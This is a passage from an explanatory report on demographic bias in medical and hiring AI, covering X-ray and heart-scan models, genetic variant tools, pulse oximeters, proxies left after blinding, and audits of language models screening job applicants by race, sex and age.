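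Only one collection, MIMIC-CXR from Boston, had data on race and insurance. In it, the models missed disease more often in women, black and Hispanic patients, people under 20 and patients on Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes. They also missed it more often in Hispanic women than in white women. The same groups generally had fewer false alarms, so the models were labelling these patients healthy too often rather than making more errors of every kind.

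Under-representation cannot explain all of these gaps. In MIMIC, 48% of the images were of women, and the smallest subgroups did not consistently fare worst. Errors in the labels may also contribute. Software had extracted the labels from radiologists' reports, and nobody had checked whether it worked equally well for every group. If doctors overlook disease more often in some patients, the labels contain those oversights too, and the measured gaps could be too large or too small.

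Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, tested CheXzero, a 2022 model that learned by matching X-rays to the text of radiologists' reports. On 666 images from Stanford, it was about as good as three radiologists at detecting several conditions, with AUROCs of 0.92 to 0.94 for the three conditions the researchers highlighted. Although it was trained without disease labels, its rates of missed disease differed more by sex, race and age than the radiologists' did.

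The study's statistics make the comparison look more certain than it is. Some of its P values, which should give the probability of so large a difference arising by chance, are below 10⁻²⁰⁰. The test the researchers used could not produce values that small from 666 images, so they probably compared resampled copies of the same images. If those images resemble the full Stanford collection, only about 36 show black patients. The same researchers also tested CheXzero on 39,053 images from Spain. Its miss rates for men and women differed by more than five percentage points for 31 of 48 findings. Both sexes were about equally common in the Spanish collection, so adding women would not obviously close this gap either.

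### Heart scans

Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) of the heart allows a cleaner test, because experts can trace the heart's outline by hand and compare it with a model's. In *Fairness in Cardiac Magnetic Resonance Imaging*, Puyol-Antón, Ruijsink and colleagues (2022) trained a model on scans of 4,410 healthy volunteers from UK Biobank, a large British research study. They tested it on another 1,250 volunteers, with a similar ethnic mix in each set. The Dice score measures how much two outlines overlap, from 0 to 100%. Ejection fraction is the share of blood that the heart's main chamber pumps out with each beat, and doctors use it to classify heart failure.

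| Ethnic group | People in training data | People tested | Average Dice score | Average error in ejection fraction (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3,570 | 1,025 | 92.4% | 2.1 |
| Asian | 313 | 83 | 88.3% | 4.0 |
| Black | 190 | 47 | 86.0% | 3.3 |
| Other | 144 | 34 | 86.0% | 4.3 |
| Mixed | 136 | 34 | 84.5% | 4.1 |
| Chinese | 87 | 27 | 83.8% | 4.7 |

The groups rank in the same order by Dice score as by number of people in the training data. Men and women, who were about equal in number, had almost the same scores. Age, body size, blood pressure and other recorded differences did not explain the ethnic gap. The pattern fits under-representation well, although the five smaller groups together had only 225 people in the test.

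A few points of ejection fraction can move a patient across a diagnostic boundary. Puyol-Antón and colleagues trained a second model on data that also included people with diseased heart muscle. When they used its measurements to decide who belonged in the category with the weakest pumping, 10 of 43 minority patients and 4 of 107 white patients were misclassified. The experiment used stored scans, so no patient received a wrong diagnosis.

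Members of the same team later looked for the cause by studying 218 black and 218 white volunteers matched by age and sex (*An investigation into the causes of race bias*, Lee, Puyol-Antón and colleagues, 2025). The scans differed mostly outside the heart, in body fat and in artefacts (false patterns the scanner creates). A model that traces the heart uses the whole picture for context, so unfamiliar surroundings can make its outline of the heart less accurate. Cropping the scans around the heart narrowed the gap but did not close it. The gap also remained when the volunteers were matched by body-mass index as well as age and sex.

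Other recent results are more encouraging. *Understanding-informed Bias Mitigation for Fair CMR Segmentation* (2025) tested a model trained on UK Biobank on scans from elsewhere. The black–white gap in the median Dice score was 0.9 points for the main chamber and 1.4 for its muscular wall, and neither gap was statistically significant. In 2022, the corresponding gaps in average scores were 3.7 and 4.0 points. The problem may be smaller outside UK Biobank, or the newer test may have been too small to confirm a modest gap.

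The evidence for CineMA, a general model for heart scans, is weaker. *A versatile foundation model for cine cardiac magnetic resonance image analysis tasks* (2025) reported reduced ethnic bias, even though 91% of the UK Biobank participants were white. The study had no correct measurements to compare with, so it assumed that a fair model would find good heart function equally often in white and non-white people. But in the 2022 study, hand-traced scans gave an average ejection fraction of 59% for white volunteers and 65% for Asian volunteers, so a model that gives similar results for the groups could be wrong about both.

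Models' accuracy at segmenting prostate MRI scans can differ between black and white patients, and the gap depends on the training data. *An investigation of race bias in deep learning-based segmentation of prostate MRI* (2025) varied the mix of black and white patients in training and tested each model on 32 matched patients. Raising the share of black patients slightly narrowed the gap, and an equal mix gave the best results for both groups. A model trained on public data from patients of unknown race had no gap.

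### Genetic variants

Geneticists call a genetic variant pathogenic if they think it causes disease. Rarity is part of the evidence, because a variant that many healthy people carry is unlikely to cause a serious inherited illness. But a variant can look rare just because a database has few people from the population in which it is common. If 2% of a population carry a harmless variant, a random sample of ten people from that population has an 82% chance of including no carriers, compared with about 0.2% for a sample of 300.

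This led to misdiagnoses of hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, an inherited thickening of the heart muscle. Brunt and Northrup (2023), in *Ensuring Equity, Diversity, and Inclusiveness in Genetic Analysis*, describe five variants linked to the disease that geneticists downgraded after finding they were more common in black Americans than in white Americans. Manrai and colleagues first reported this finding in 2016. *Genetic testing including targeted gene panel in a diverse clinical population* reports that the errors led doctors to screen patients' relatives, advise carriers to limit their activity and, in some cases, consider implanting a defibrillator. People made these errors, but software is now trained and tested on databases of such classifications.

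Current tools for predicting whether a genetic variant is harmful seem to have avoided most of the problem. Hoffing, Zeiberg and colleagues (2026) examined such tools, including Google DeepMind's AlphaMissense, in *Ancestry-specific performance of variant effect predictors in clinical variant classification*. When they pooled all variants, the tools' accuracy for people of European ancestry differed significantly from that for other groups in nearly all of 15 comparisons. When they compared variants of similar rarity, only 5 of 42 comparisons were significant, and the differences were small.

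The pooled comparison is misleading. The tools are more accurate on rarer variants, and the databases contain more very rare variants from Europeans because they contain more Europeans. Suppose a tool is right about 95% of very rare variants and 80% of the others, regardless of the person's ancestry. If 80% of the European variants are very rare, the tool's accuracy for Europeans is 92%. If 40% of the African variants are very rare, its accuracy for Africans is 86%. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which combining unlike cases creates or reverses a difference.

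*Evaluating variant pathogenicity prediction tools to establish African inclusive guidelines* (2025), a separate comparison with similar results, tested 54 tools on variants from 50 African and 50 European men with prostate cancer. Average sensitivity was 0.68 for the African variants and 0.70 for the European ones, but the tools scored slightly better on the African variants by a measure that also counts false alarms. Some individual tools had larger gaps. ClinPred detected 67% of harmful African variants and 48% of European ones, while VARITY-ER-LOO had a similar gap in favour of the European variants. A laboratory's choice of tool could therefore introduce a gap.

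These tests use existing classifications as the correct answers, so a tool that repeats an old mistake about an African variant would be scored as correct. Tools can also be equally accurate on each variant and still give people of African ancestry more inconclusive results. In nearly 5,000 genes enriched for links to disease, Hoffing and colleagues found an average of 161 rare protein-changing variants per person of African ancestry and 94 per European. The tools could not classify about 35 of the 161 either way, more than in any other group.

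### A heart-disease test with little racial bias

A study of transthyretin cardiac amyloidosis, a disease in which a misfolded protein builds up in the heart, gives a more complete picture of a working medical product. The disease is more common among black Americans, and doctors more often miss it or diagnose it late in black patients. *Evaluating the Performance and Potential Bias of Predictive Models* (Hourmozdi, Easton and colleagues, 2025) compared four models on 176 confirmed cases and 3,192 other heart-failure patients at an 11-hospital American health system.

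EchoGo Amyloidosis, a commercial model that reads ultrasound videos of the heart, was the most accurate, with an AUROC of 0.92. It detected 88% of cases among black patients and 83% among white patients. EchoNet-LVH, another ultrasound model, detected 54% among black patients and 56% among white patients. A simple score based on age, sex, blood-pressure history and heart measurements detected 68% and 64%. The fourth model used insurance records and did no better than chance, so the researchers dropped it from the bias analysis. They concluded that using any of the other three in their own health system carried a low risk of harm from racial bias.

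The 59 black cases are enough to rule out a very large failure, since EchoGo's true sensitivity for black patients is plausibly between about 77% and 95%. There were too few Hispanic cases for a useful estimate. The published rates imply that there were just five and that EchoGo detected four, which is compatible with a true sensitivity anywhere from 28% to 99%.

EchoGo wrongly flagged 18% of black patients without the disease, compared with 8% of white ones. The researchers gave priority to missed cases, which makes sense for a treatable disease that doctors often overlook in black patients, but the additional false alarms lead to extra tests.

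Other features of the study could make the models look better than they are. The researchers left out 1,432 of the original 4,800 patients because one or both ultrasound models could not produce a usable result for them. Three authors work for Ultromics, which makes EchoGo. The confirmed cases include only patients whose doctor had already suspected the disease and ordered a definitive test, so the 59 would exclude any black patients whose disease doctors missed because it looked unusual. The result is still useful evidence that a known inequality in diagnosis does not have to lead to a lower detection rate in software.

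### Older patients

Older people can be missing from research even when they make up a large share of hospital patients. Clinical trials have often set an upper age limit or excluded people with several illnesses, and the illness rule also excludes many older patients. Both restrictions can also apply to research collections. UK Biobank recruited people aged 40 to 69, and the 2022 heart-scan study then excluded anyone with known heart, lung or kidney disease, among other conditions. The study's participants were about 62 on average. Its results provide little evidence of how well the model would trace the heart of an 85-year-old with heart failure.

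The share of images from people over 80 varies widely between public X-ray collections. Yang and colleagues counted 23% in the Spanish collection, 16% in the one from Stanford, 5% in a Vietnamese collection and under 1% in one from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The NIH hospital admits patients because they have an illness its researchers are studying, which may explain why so few are very old. Published figures can also differ for the same collection. Yang and colleagues put the share over 80 in the Boston images at 15%, while Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues put it at 7%.

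Older patients can still get worse results when they are well represented in the data, though the errors are often of a different kind. In the Boston images, CheXzero missed disease most often in patients aged 18 to 40. Among women, the rate of missed disease differed by around 20 percentage points between those aged 18 to 40 and those over 80. False alarms were more common in older patients, which made them more likely to face unnecessary tests.

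A likely reason is that illness is more common in old age, and X-rays contain signs of age that a model can use. For example, an ambiguous shadow might be twice as common in ill patients as in healthy ones. If 60% of older patients and 10% of younger patients are ill, the shadow raises an older patient's probability of illness to 75% and a younger patient's to 18%. A model that flags everyone above 50% will flag the older patient and clear the younger one, although their X-rays show the same shadow. Both probabilities are correct, but most of the model's errors will be missed illnesses in younger patients and false alarms in older ones.

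The evidence that older patients' disease goes undetected is weaker. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found the highest rate of missed disease among the over-80s in the NIH collection, but that estimate comes from only 37 images. In the Spanish collection, the miss rates of the youngest adults and the over-80s differed by more than 20 percentage points for 45 of 48 findings. The reported gap was 100 points for one finding, a breathing tube in the neck, but only 163 images across all ages showed such a tube, so that figure probably reflects a handful of young patients.

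Audits often leave out age. The amyloidosis patients were 79 years old on average, but the bias analysis compared only racial and ethnic groups, so it cannot show whether the models work as well for 90-year-olds as for 70-year-olds.

### What published studies disclose

Doctors can rarely check whether a model's training data included people like their patients. *Gender and racial bias unveiled* (Otokiti, Shih and Williams, 2025) reviewed 390 studies of AI models meant to guide patient care. About 84% did not report the racial make-up of their training data, and 31% did not report the balance of men and women. Among American studies, 44% left out race and 23% left out the balance of men and women. Only 16% of the models used open data, so outsiders usually could not check the data themselves.

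Almost a third of the studies behind the 84% came from China, Taiwan or Hong Kong, where researchers may see little reason to use American racial categories. American studies made up less than a fifth of the sample but nearly two-thirds of those that reported race, so the 44% is a better guide to practice in the United States. Otokiti and colleagues also cite earlier work in which 70–90% of the American patient groups used to train clinical models came from just three states, California, Massachusetts and New York.

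The review did not count how many studies reported age. A much smaller review, *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Biases in Predictive Models for Cancer Diagnosis* (Smiley, Reategui-Rivera and colleagues, 2025), examined nine papers from one cancer journal. Five described their participants' social and demographic characteristics throughout training and testing, and five gave results for subgroups defined by features like age, sex or type of cancer.

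### When the measurement is wrong

Pulse oximeters read too high on dark skin, on average, because skin pigment absorbs some of the light they use to estimate blood oxygen. They shine red and infrared light through a finger and measure how much of each gets through. Suppose a hospital gives extra oxygen to patients who read below 92%, and its oximeters read two points too high for one group. A patient in that group whose true level is 90% will read 92% and won't get extra oxygen.

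Collecting more readings does not help. If each reading has a constant error b and a random error with variance σ², the average of n readings has a mean squared error of

b² + σ²/n.

Taking more readings shrinks the second term but does not change b². Kulkarni and Visweswaran warn that AI models may pass on and amplify the oximeters' errors, and that having too few dark-skinned patients in the training data can make this worse.

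If the label comes from a laboratory blood test, a model could learn that the same oximeter reading means less oxygen in some patients than in others. It would need data on their skin tone, which medical records seldom include, or a proxy for it. If the label also comes from the oximeter, no test on those records will reveal the error.

In kidney medicine, by contrast, experts built race into the measurement on purpose. Doctors usually estimate kidney function from creatinine, a waste product of muscle that healthy kidneys remove from the blood. In the studies behind a widely used 2009 equation, black participants had higher creatinine on average than others with the same measured kidney function. The equation therefore multiplied black patients' estimates by 1.159, which made their kidneys appear healthier. This correction came from an average difference between two broad groups, but it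 applied to every black patient, including those of mixed ancestry and those whose bodies were very different from the average.

The correction could delay treatment. In the United States, patients can start building up waiting time for a kidney transplant when their estimated kidney function falls to 20 or below. A black patient whose estimate would have been 18 without the correction got 20.9 with it, and could not start until their kidneys deteriorated further.

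In 2021 a task force of the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology recommended a new equation for estimating kidney function, refitted without race, and American laboratories have widely adopted it. It lowers the average estimate for black patients, so more of them count as having kidney disease and qualify earlier for specialist care. From 2023 the US transplant network required hospitals to find black candidates whose waiting time had started late because of the old equation and to credit them with the lost time.

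The new equation, which leaves out race, tends to put kidney function slightly too low for black patients and slightly too high for others. A lower estimate can bring a transplant forward, but it can also lead a doctor to reduce the dose of a drug or turn down a potential kidney donor. Laboratories can reduce both errors by also measuring cystatin C, a blood protein whose level depends less on muscle than creatinine's does.

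## Why deleting age or race from the data is not enough

Experts could take race out of the kidney equation because it appeared there as a single multiplier. The same remedy is tempting for a trained model, and the argument for it goes like this:

1. A model can use only the information in its inputs.
2. Deleting the age column removes the information about age.
3. The model is biased because it uses that information.
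4. Therefore, deleting the column removes the bias.

Deleting age or race from the data stops a model from using that field directly, but other features usually still reveal age. Even a model that never uses anyone's race or age can do harm if it relies on faulty pulse-oximeter readings or was trained on data from too few older patients.

### How weak clues add up

Suppose a fifth of a firm's applicants are over 50, and the firm deletes their dates of birth. Applicants over 50 are three times as likely as younger ones to list old software such as Lotus Notes or WordPerfect on their résumés, five times as likely to have a career of more than 20 years, and eight times as likely to have a degree from before 2000. Bayes' rule multiplies the initial odds that an applicant is over 50, here 1 to 4, by each of these numbers.

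| What the résumé shows | Probability that the applicant is over 50 |
|---|---|
| Nothing relevant | 20% |
| Old software | 43% |
| Old software and a long career | 79% |
| Old software, a long career and an early degree | 97% |

The 97% figure assumes that the clues are independent within each age group. In practice they overlap, since people who graduated long ago tend to have long careers, so the true figure would be somewhat lower. Deleting the graduation year would still leave the other two clues.

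Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, measured how well such clues combine to reveal sex and ethnicity. They generated 100 résumés without names for jobs in Singapore, and made 40 versions of each by adding languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies associated with particular groups. They then used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to predict the applicants' sex and scored the predictions by F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed and wrongly assigned cases. With only languages, the model scored 0.47, about the same as chance. Adding activities raised the score to 0.77, then adding volunteering raised it to 0.86 and adding hobbies raised it to 0.98. The researchers deliberately chose stereotypical clues, so real résumés probably reveal less.

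### Features that also matter for the job

Some proxies contain no information except group membership. In *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026) paired each of 30 anonymous job profiles with 40 different names and had language models write résumés from them in German. The researchers then deleted the names and neutralised gendered job titles. A simple program that weighed individual words could still predict whether the name had been a man's or a woman's, with 82.5% accuracy for GPT-4o-mini's résumés and 87.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's. The program did little better than chance at distinguishing Turkish names from German ones.

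The strongest clue to sex was *Fachkraft*, a gender-neutral word for a skilled worker, which the language models used more often for women. Men and women had identical profiles, so the word carried no information about skill. An employer can remove a proxy like this without losing information about skill, and an applicant can avoid introducing it by leaving their name out of the prompt.

Experience is harder to deal with because it reveals age and also matters for many jobs. Suppose applicants with long careers are 10 points better at a job on average, and past recruiters took 15 points off everyone over 50. Suppose also that 80% of applicants with long careers are over 50, compared with 10% of the rest. A model trained on the recruiters' scores without the age column adds 10 points for a long career but also takes off 12 (80% of 15). It takes 1.5 points off everyone else (10% of 15). Applicants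 with long careers therefore score half a point lower than the rest, although they are 10 points better at the job. Younger people with long careers lose the 12 points too.

In this example, deleting age makes the bias harder to remove. If the firm keeps age in the training data, the model can separate the two effects, adding 10 points for a long career and subtracting 15 for being over 50. The firm can then score applicants as if they were all the same age, which removes the penalty and keeps the credit for experience.

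Some features are related to both age and job performance. To decide whether a fair screen may use one, employers can check whether it still predicts performance among applicants of the same age. They can also consider whether they could measure the relevant skill directly.

"Digital native" fails the second check because it refers to people who grew up with digital technology, and so describes when someone was born. An employer that needs people who can use a particular program can set a short test, which a capable 60-year-old will pass and some 25-year-olds will fail.

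Career gaps are harder to judge. A surgeon who has not operated for six years may need retraining, so recent practice is relevant. But gaps also reveal illness and time spent raising children, and a model that counts every gap could penalise a parent for spending two years at home in 1998. Asking when the applicant last did the relevant work avoids most of this problem.

"Overqualified" is the hardest of these cases. Employers usually worry that the applicant will soon leave for something better, and they are sometimes right. But their evidence is typically a long record of senior work, which older applicants are more likely to have. An employer can state the salary and duties and ask whether the applicant wants the job on those terms. If it relies on data about past resignations instead, it should compare people of the same age and check whether it pressured the older ones to leave.

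### What de-identified résumés still reveal

In the Singapore study, languages alone revealed ethnicity almost perfectly, but an employer can easily delete them from a résumé. In *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) tested whether background could still be inferred without that clue. They wrote 20 résumés for professional jobs in Sydney, each listing English as the only language. They then added text about community work, activities and interests that suggested an Anglo, First Nations, Chinese, Indian or Vietnamese background. The clues came in three strengths, from explicit to subtle, and there were 620 résumés in total, including versions with no clues.

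Nine open-weight language models, which anyone can download, read the résumés one at a time and could either name a background or answer "cannot determine". Overall, they identified the intended background 75.7% of the time. All nine were right every time when the clues were explicit, but their success rates ranged from 8.6% to 69.0% when the clues were faintest. A test that used only explicit clues would have missed these differences between models.

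Chen and Xiao then tested whether the clues affected hiring decisions. When they forced the models to choose between two résumés, the results looked like severe discrimination, with an impact ratio of 0.39 relative to an Anglo comparator. When they allowed ties, seven of the nine models rated at least 94% of pairs as ties, and the apparent discrimination disappeared.

When a model has to pick one résumé, a trivial preference can decide the result every time. In this test, the models mostly picked whichever résumé came first. They also more often chose résumés with a neutral extra section over those that suggested any of the five backgrounds, including Anglo. When the models scored applicants separately out of 100, the scores of minority and Anglo applicants differed by less than 0.13 points.

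Most models also shortlisted everyone, but this is weak evidence of fairness because every applicant met all the mandatory requirements. The models might treat borderline applicants differently. An employer choosing 50 people from 1,000 has to choose between nearly equal applicants, so a tiny preference could matter unless the employer picks among them by lottery.

Tan and colleagues did allow ties and still found differences. Across 18 models, the most successful group's win rate was about seven percentage points higher on average than the least successful group's, and Chinese men most often came first. In a separate test of four models, the Chinese version won most often even when the stated language was the only difference. The résumés Tan and colleagues used included small weaknesses, which left more room for the scores to vary. Removing names clearly does not hide an applicant's background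 from a language model, but the effect on decisions seems much smaller than one would expect from a ratio of 0.39. Neither study tested age.

### Race recognition from X-rays

Medical images are harder to redact than résumés. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained models to predict patients' self-reported race from medical images, a task radiologists do not know how to do. On chest X-rays, the models reached AUROCs of 0.91 to 0.99, even on images from hospitals outside their training data.

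Differences in age, sex, disease and body build explained little of the models' ability to identify a patient's race from X-rays. Body-mass index alone gave an AUROC of 0.55, and a combination of all four factors gave at most 0.65. The image models still worked after the researchers had filtered the X-rays so heavily that radiologists on the team could not recognize them as X-rays. The models could also usually identify race from one-ninth of an image. Gichoya and colleagues concluded that making an image model "colorblind" might be impossible.

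Researchers disagree about what models detect when they predict race from medical images. *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (Lotter, 2024) found that the way hospitals take X-rays contributes to race recognition, and that correcting for this reduces bias in missed diagnoses. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2026) cites work showing that the mix of light and dark pixels is enough to predict race. *RadDiff* (2026) attributes race prediction largely to non-biological differences between images. But Gichoya and colleagues could still predict race from images taken at a single hospital with one type of equipment, so differences between hospitals or machines cannot be the whole explanation.

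Whether a diagnostic model uses race matters more to patients than whether it can recognise race. Gichoya and colleagues' experiments showed only that models can learn to recognise race, though the researchers warned that diagnostic models appear to use it. In *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) took a model trained to detect disease, kept its internal features fixed and trained a new final layer to predict race. The AUROC was 0.78 to 0.80. It was 0.77 to 0.79 when they did the same with a model trained only on ordinary photographs, which could not have learned to use race in diagnosis because it had never processed an X-ray. Recovering race from a model's features is therefore poor evidence that its diagnoses depend on race.

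Glocker and colleagues also rebalanced the test patients by race, age and how common disease was in each group. This removed most of the racial gap in how often the model wrongly classified patients as healthy. The one remaining difference was in the Stanford collection, where the model detected fluid around the lungs in 72% of affected black patients and 78% of affected white patients. The researchers found no strong evidence that the model used race, but they could not rule it out. Rebalancing cannot correct labels that are wrong because a doctor missed the diagnosis.

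Attempts to remove demographic information from X-ray models have had mixed results. Sutariya and Petersen found that cropping images around the lungs slightly reduced race recognition on images from another hospital, with almost no loss of diagnostic accuracy. Blacking out everything except the lungs and a margin around them reduced race recognition further, but made diagnosis noticeably worse.

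Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, used a mathematical procedure to remove the information that a linear model could use to predict sex, race or age. With features from an image model called BiomedCLIP, the original classifier labelled ill patients under 40 healthy 16.7 percentage points more often than ill patients aged 60 to 80. Erasure cut this gap to 5.4 points. But ill patients aged 80 and over, who had been missed 2.7 points less often than the 60-to-80 group, were now missed 3.5 points more often. In a second image model, a more flexible program could still identify sex almost perfectly after the erasure. The age results come from only three training runs, but they show why a smaller gap for one group does not mean a correction has succeeded.

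### When a clinical model should use age or sex

The same measurement can mean different things in different patients. Suppose a blood test for heart damage averages 10 in healthy men and 6 in healthy women. Damage adds 8 points in both sexes, and results vary around each average with a standard deviation of 4. Half the patients tested have heart damage.

| Rule | Ill men missed | Ill women missed | Overall accuracy |
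|---|---|---|---|
| One cut-off of 12 for everyone | 7% | 31% | 81% |
| Cut-offs of 14 for men and 10 for women | 16% | 16% | 84% |

The cut-off of 12 is the most accurate choice for a rule that ignores sex, but it misses more than four times as many ill women as ill men. Taking sex into account makes the test more accurate overall and equalises the miss rates, although it misses more ill men than before. A similar argument applies to age when the normal range changes as people get older.

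Hoche, Mineeva and colleagues (2025), in *What makes clinical machine learning fair?*, warn that hiding age or sex can make a clinical model worse. They base this warning on medical reasoning and did not compare models with and without those attributes. They did test a different change, for one patient group, in a model that predicts circulatory failure in intensive care. The model caught only 48% of failures in neurological patients, whose doctors often use drugs to keep their blood pressure high. The label counted low blood pressure as a sign of failure, so the researchers raised the label's blood pressure threshold for these patients, and detection rose to 63%. Part of the rise may be due to the new threshold changing which events counted as failures.

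The case for using race is weaker than the case for using age or sex, because race is often a crude substitute for something doctors could measure, as it was in the kidney equations.

### When to hide an attribute and why to record it

Blinding helps most when an attribute has no bearing on the outcome and little else in the data reveals it. For this reason, removing names from job applications is a sensible precaution, especially when people read the applications. Blinding can also help when the label is biased. For example, leaving out past spending and demographic details improved the selection of ill patients. Blinding does harm when the attribute changes what other measurements mean. In hiring, it also removes any allowance recruiters were making for a disadvantaged group, which could lower that group's chances.

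Developers can hide an attribute from a model without deleting it from every record. Without a record of age, nobody can calculate an impact ratio for older applicants. For example, a screen that passes 200 of 1,000 applicants may have passed 40 of the 200 older ones or only five, and nobody could tell which.

Hoche and colleagues had data on sex, so they could calculate that their model would miss 23 more failures among 1,000 men than among 1,000 women with the same number of failures. They could not check for ethnicity in the same way because the hospital data did not include it. Gichoya and colleagues recommend including self-reported race in image collections where possible. Missing age data is an issue in the Workday lawsuit. An employer can ask for age on a separate form, keep the answers from the screening system and the recruiters, and give them only to the people who check the results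 for bias.

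## What language models inherit from text, and what later training changes

The models at Amazon and Optum learned from records of earlier applicants and patients. A language model can do similar work without such records. For example, an employer can paste a job advertisement and a résumé into a chatbot and ask whether to interview the applicant. Any bias in the answer comes from the text the model learned from, its later training, or how the employer phrased the question.

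### Two stages of training

In pre-training, the developer runs the model on a huge collection of text, much of it from the web, and adjusts it to predict each word from the words before it. (Models actually work with tokens, which are words or parts of words.) Training reduces the loss

L = −Σ log P(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁),

where wₜ is the word in position t. The loss is small when the model gives a high probability to the words that really come next. The label Y is therefore just the next word, whatever the text is about. Web text includes job advertisements, career advice, biographies and medical articles, and a model can't predict it well without learning which skills go with which jobs. It also learns how writers tend to describe people of different ages, sexes and races. The product is a base model, which continues a text but doesn't reliably follow instructions.

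Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers written by people or other models. Preference optimisation comes next, using pairs of answers to make the better one in each pair more probable. Many developers then add reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems.

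The finished model can screen résumés because screening means answering a question about a text. The model assigns a probability to each possible answer, such as "yes" or "no". It cannot copy an employer's past decisions if it was never given them, but fine-tuning it on the employer's hiring records reintroduces label bias.

General text has distortions of its own. In *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025) studied GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI model that had only pre-training. They measured how strongly it linked 3,495 words for kinds of people, such as "intern" and "cook", with men rather than women and with age rather than youth. The two measures correlated at 0.87, so the roles it linked with men tended to be the ones it linked with age. Eight other language models had the same pattern. In US census data, however,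 the share of women in an occupation is not correlated with the median age of its workers. A model that predicts text very well can therefore still misrepresent who does which job.

### Racial and gender gaps in newer models

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) ran a correspondence audit on 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026. They took about 6,000 real American advertisements for entry-level jobs and created four pairs of applicants for each, or 24,024 pairs. The applicants in each pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, but one had a distinctively black name and the other a distinctively white one. They prompted each model to act as a hiring manager, consider one applicant at a time and answer only "yes" or "no".

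OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, the only 2023 model tested, passed white applicants 2.12 percentage points more often than black applicants. Of the 13 later models, nine significantly favoured black applicants, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four had no significant gap. Two of the nine gaps are no longer significant after correcting for the number of models tested. The table gives five of the 14 results.

| Model | Release | Only the white applicant passed (b) | Only the black applicant passed (c) | Gap in favour of white applicants (points) |
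|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 953 | 443 | +2.12 |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | 381 | 527 | −0.61 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | 1,460 | 2,183 | −3.01 |
| GPT-oss-120b | August 2025 | 1,382 | 1,421 | −0.16 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | 871 | 904 | −0.14 |

To check whether a gap could be due to chance, Gao and colleagues used McNemar's test. It ignores the pairs in which both applicants passed or both failed and compares the other two counts, b and c. If names made no difference on average, b and c would be about equal. The test statistic is

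χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c),

and chance alone pushes it above 3.84 only 5% of the time. For GPT-3.5-turbo it is 509²/1,396, or about 186. For GPT-5.4-mini it is 32²/1,775, or about 0.6.

The test shows whether a model favours one group overall, but not how often the name changed the decision. GPT-oss-120b treated the two applicants differently in 2,803 pairs, 12% of the total. It passed only 13% of applicants, and in roughly 44% of the cases where it passed the white applicant, it rejected the otherwise identical black applicant. The reverse happened about as often, so the differences almost cancelled out. Some of them may be random variation in the way online services run a model, but a model can have a gap close to zero and still make many arbitrary decisions.

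One-word answers also don't show how strongly a model favors one answer over the other. Gao and colleagues set the models to give whichever answer was more probable. If the probability of "yes" is 0.95 with one name and 0.55 with the other, both applicants pass and the audit records no difference. If the probabilities are 0.51 and 0.49, only one passes. This loss of detail matters most for a model like GPT-3.5-turbo, which passed 91% of applicants. An employer that ranks 1,000 people and reads the top 50 résumés could see a very different gap. The researchers also turned off step-by-step reasoning in OpenAI's newest models, though an employer might leave it on.

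The results for sex were similar. In 48,048 pairs per model, GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points. Of the 12 later models tested, ten favoured women by 0.2 to 5.8 points, and two had no significant gap.

Gao and colleagues suggest that changes in post-training reversed the gaps. Their audit can't confirm this, because all 14 models, including GPT-3.5-turbo, had already been post-trained. It also uses only one model to represent 2023. A better test would compare each assistant with the base model it came from.

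### Post-training and older applicants

*Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) made that comparison for ten models from ten developers, all released in 2025 or later. The researchers generated short applicant profiles using data on real vacancies and careers in 76 graduate occupations. Each profile had a job title, a degree, a graduation year and a few skills. Each prompt described a vacancy and two applicants, and the model had to choose one to interview.

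The researchers then changed only one applicant's name and graduation year, to suggest a black or white man or woman aged either 22–35 or 45–58. Each version of each model made 121,600 choices. The altered profile came first in half of them, so any tendency to pick the first applicant would cancel out.

On average, the base models chose older applicants 2.1 percentage points less often than younger ones. For the post-trained models the gap was 5.7 points, so post-training added 3.6 points. The paper's abstract describes this as "3.6% less likely", but the figure is in percentage points. If the average callback rate is about 50%, as one would expect when a model chooses between two similar people, a 5.7-point gap means callback rates of roughly 53% for younger applicants and 47% for older ones.

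The same experiment only weakly supports Gao and colleagues' explanation for race and sex. Post-training shifted choices towards black applicants by 1.5 points, but nearly all of that shift came from two models, Gemma 3 and Granite 4. It shifted choices towards women by 1.1 points, although the base models already favoured women by 2.0 points. The shift against older applicants was more consistent, appearing in eight of the ten models.

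The table shows the age gap for each model, rounded to the nearest point. The second column shows how strongly a better match between the applicant's skills and the vacancy raised the base model's callback rate.

| Model | Base model's response to skills | Age gap, base model (points) | Age gap, post-trained model (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 | 2.23 | −3 | −1 |
| GLM 4 | 2.22 | −6 | −13 |
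| Falcon H1 | 1.92 | −4 | −2 |
| Ernie 4.5 | 1.71 | 0 | −2 |
| Olmo 3 | 1.30 | −5 | −9 |
| Ministral 3 | 0.59 | −2 | −6 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.30 | −1 | −2 |
| Nemotron Nano 3 | 0.20 | 0 | −5 |
| Moonlight | 0.06 | 0 | −5 |
| Granite 4 | 0.03 | 0 | −10 |

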